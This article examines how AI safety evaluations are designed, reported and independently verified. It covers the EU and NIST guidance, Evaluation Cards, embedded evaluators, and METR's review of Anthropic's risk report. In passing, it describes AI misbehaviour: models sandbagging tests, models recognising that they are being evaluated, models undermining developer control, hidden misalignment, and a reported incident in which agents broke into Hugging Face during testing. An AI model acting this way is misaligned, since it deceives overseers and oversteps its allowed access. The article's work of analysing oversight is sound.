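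Signatories of the Code commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They must draw out a model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, guard against a model that deliberately does badly, and test under conditions that match its expected use. Outside evaluators must also take part, with some exceptions, such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. These commitments relate to all five assumptions. But the Code's safety chapter covers only systemic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so it does not apply to a pharmacy's chatbot that recommends the wrong painkiller. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

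NIST's draft AI 800-2, which the agency opened for comment in January 2026, offers voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to learn before they choose a benchmark, record how they ran it, estimate the uncertainty and qualify the claims they make from the result. Bean and colleagues end their review of 445 benchmarks with similar advice, which is also voluntary. They add that developers should prepare for contamination, examine errors as well as count them, and justify the belief that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

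The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that small changes in prompt wording can produce large differences in scores. It also distinguishes absolute risk, such as whether a system is biased at all, from marginal risk, which is the risk the system adds to what people could already do without it. A claim about help with poisons may be about marginal risk, because search engines exist, and readers need to know which kind of risk a claim describes.

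Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report safety tests. It explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

In its summary, Anthropic defines a safety evaluation by the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" This definition fits a test of single answers but leaves out much of what a product does over a month of use. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, separate guidance for applicants to a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks for a clearly defined construct and for tests that count needless refusals as failures.

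| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation and documented adversarial testing |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Validity, realistic conditions, outside evaluators |
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Voluntary | Stated objectives, uncertainty, qualified claims |
| Anthropic's recommendations | Voluntary | Advice on design, running and reporting |
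| Evaluation Cards | Voluntary | A shared record of each result and what it omits |

### Evaluation Cards and the missing details

Reporting rules have failed before because filling in forms is tedious and brings no reward. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by collecting the information automatically from published results, benchmark descriptions and model lists. They call the result "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", so a card with gaps is still valid and the gaps are visible.

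Each card traces a score through up to five levels: a family of tests, a collection, a benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the scoring rule. For example, the 0.994 announced for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version that a third party ran. With the same procedure, a reader could get from the invented developer's 2% to the result for fraud alone.

The cards also carry warnings about reproducibility, missing documentation, who reported a score, and whether two scores are comparable. Reuel and colleagues applied them to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the developers provided none of these settings and the third parties provided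 16.6% of them. Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Some of these gaps may come from how the data were collected, since software can miss a setting that a developer reported in an appendix. The few scores that several organisations report may also be unusual, for instance because people had reason to doubt them. Even with generous allowances for both problems, most published scores don't come with enough information for outsiders to repeat them. Cards show that this information is missing, but no one is required to add it.

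### The invented developer's claim, rewritten

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes reading a safety evaluation the way scientists read a paper, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support. The hypothetical developer measured the marks given to 300 answers and claimed that its chatbot was safe to release. With the missing details added, its statement might read as follows:

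> On 3 November 2026 the developer sent 300 public prompts to snapshot "chat-2026-10-28" through its API, with no system prompt, filters or tools. Each prompt was a single English message asking for something harmful, and the model answered it once. A judge model marked six answers (2%) as unsafe, using version 2 of a published rubric and a cut-off of 4 on a five-point scale. A person who graded 100 of the answers without seeing the judge's marks disagreed with the judge on two. The prompts are not a random sample of similar requests; if they were, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 4%. The developer found no copies of the prompts in its training data but did not check whether the model recognised the test. It has not tested the chatbot with its filters and web search on, in conversations of more than one message, in other languages, or with users in distress.

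The new statement is much less useful for advertising but more useful to a critic, who can call the same snapshot, send the same prompts and apply the same rubric. The human check's two disagreements in 100 answers would amount to about six in 300, as many as were marked unsafe. The grading could therefore affect the 2% figure as much as the model does, so the developer should have a person read every answer near the cut-off.

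*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should both state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. If the developer believes that its filters make the chatbot safer than the bare model, it should support that belief, for example with the results of sending the same 300 prompts through the finished product. Without a requirement to justify assumptions, a list of untested uses could become an unread disclaimer that protects the company.

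The words "safe to release" no longer appear because nothing in the test supports them. The developer still has to decide whether to release the chatbot, and to do so would need results from the chatbot itself, some evidence about ordinary conversations, and a reason to consider the remaining failures tolerable.

### Realistic tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Better evidence for that decision would mostly be harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can download the 300 public prompts, but they are unlike most of what customers write. Replaying 100,000 customer conversations would be far more realistic, but the developer could not publish the conversations without exposing its customers. A secret test is easier to check than the replay but harder than the public prompts, because outsiders cannot see the questions, although they can see how an organisation other than the developer scored the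 model.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A public test is enough to show that a new snapshot refuses fewer of the same requests than the old one, and a rival or a student can confirm the result in an afternoon. But a public test of blunt prompts doesn't measure how often customers receive dangerous advice, even though anyone can run it. A private test is better for that claim, provided that someone without a stake in the result can examine it.

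Testers can also narrow the gap. A company that replaces its secret questions every year could publish the old ones so that outsiders can judge the quality of past tests. A developer could run a public benchmark and a private replay on the same snapshots and report how often both rank the same snapshot as safer, as OpenAI did for its difficult prompts. If the results match over several releases, the public benchmark becomes a somewhat more credible substitute for the private replay. Neither step lets outsiders see the private evidence behind the current release.

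### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee so that they could see such evidence. Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about releasing them and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

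Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that the company has started to give similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models. OpenAI followed with a smaller trial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

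Inside access helps most with the assumptions about versions and recognition. An evaluator who sees successive stages of training can compare them, and may find when a model began to reason about being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final version comes too late for some dangers. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, well before any release. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the example is sound, since testing the finished product could not have prevented an incident that happened during development.

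The most obvious weakness is that Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, though Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting payment that depends on their findings and from having "other significant commercial business" with the company they evaluate. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so readers of its reports would want to know what else it buys from Anthropic or sells alongside it. The letter also calls for companies to embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree.

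The other difficulty is control over publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A conclusion can be hard to use without its evidence, though an evaluator can reduce this problem by describing what is missing. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

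GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear rules for escalating a serious finding. A four-month trial does not yet meet that standard.

Researchers also disagree about what evaluators should do once they are inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, much as auditors do in other industries. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature. She writes that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor can check accounts in private because accountants agree on the rules.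 Since AI evaluators have no agreed rules, Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can argue about it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to what an auditor would need. Its section on models that might act against their developers in high-stakes settings sets out eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and Anthropic gives four separate arguments for this claim. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

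METR assessed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

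These two judgements are compatible, because making a best guess requires much less evidence than confidently ruling something out. But if the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough harm, the conclusion that it is low weakens with every more capable release, even if Anthropic repeats the same alignment tests and gets the same results.

METR's October review also drew on examples withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had also given METR unpublished material for an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its March review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted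 text and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to remove.

Public tests are still needed when evaluators have inside access. A team of six with access to everything still has to choose what to measure, and other researchers cannot rerun its work. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face and a co-author of *Evaluation Cards*, said of METR's new role that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An embedded team could supply such tests by running a public benchmark on the unreleased snapshot and publishing the settings. Anyone with an account could then repeat the test after launch and see whether the released version gives the same result.
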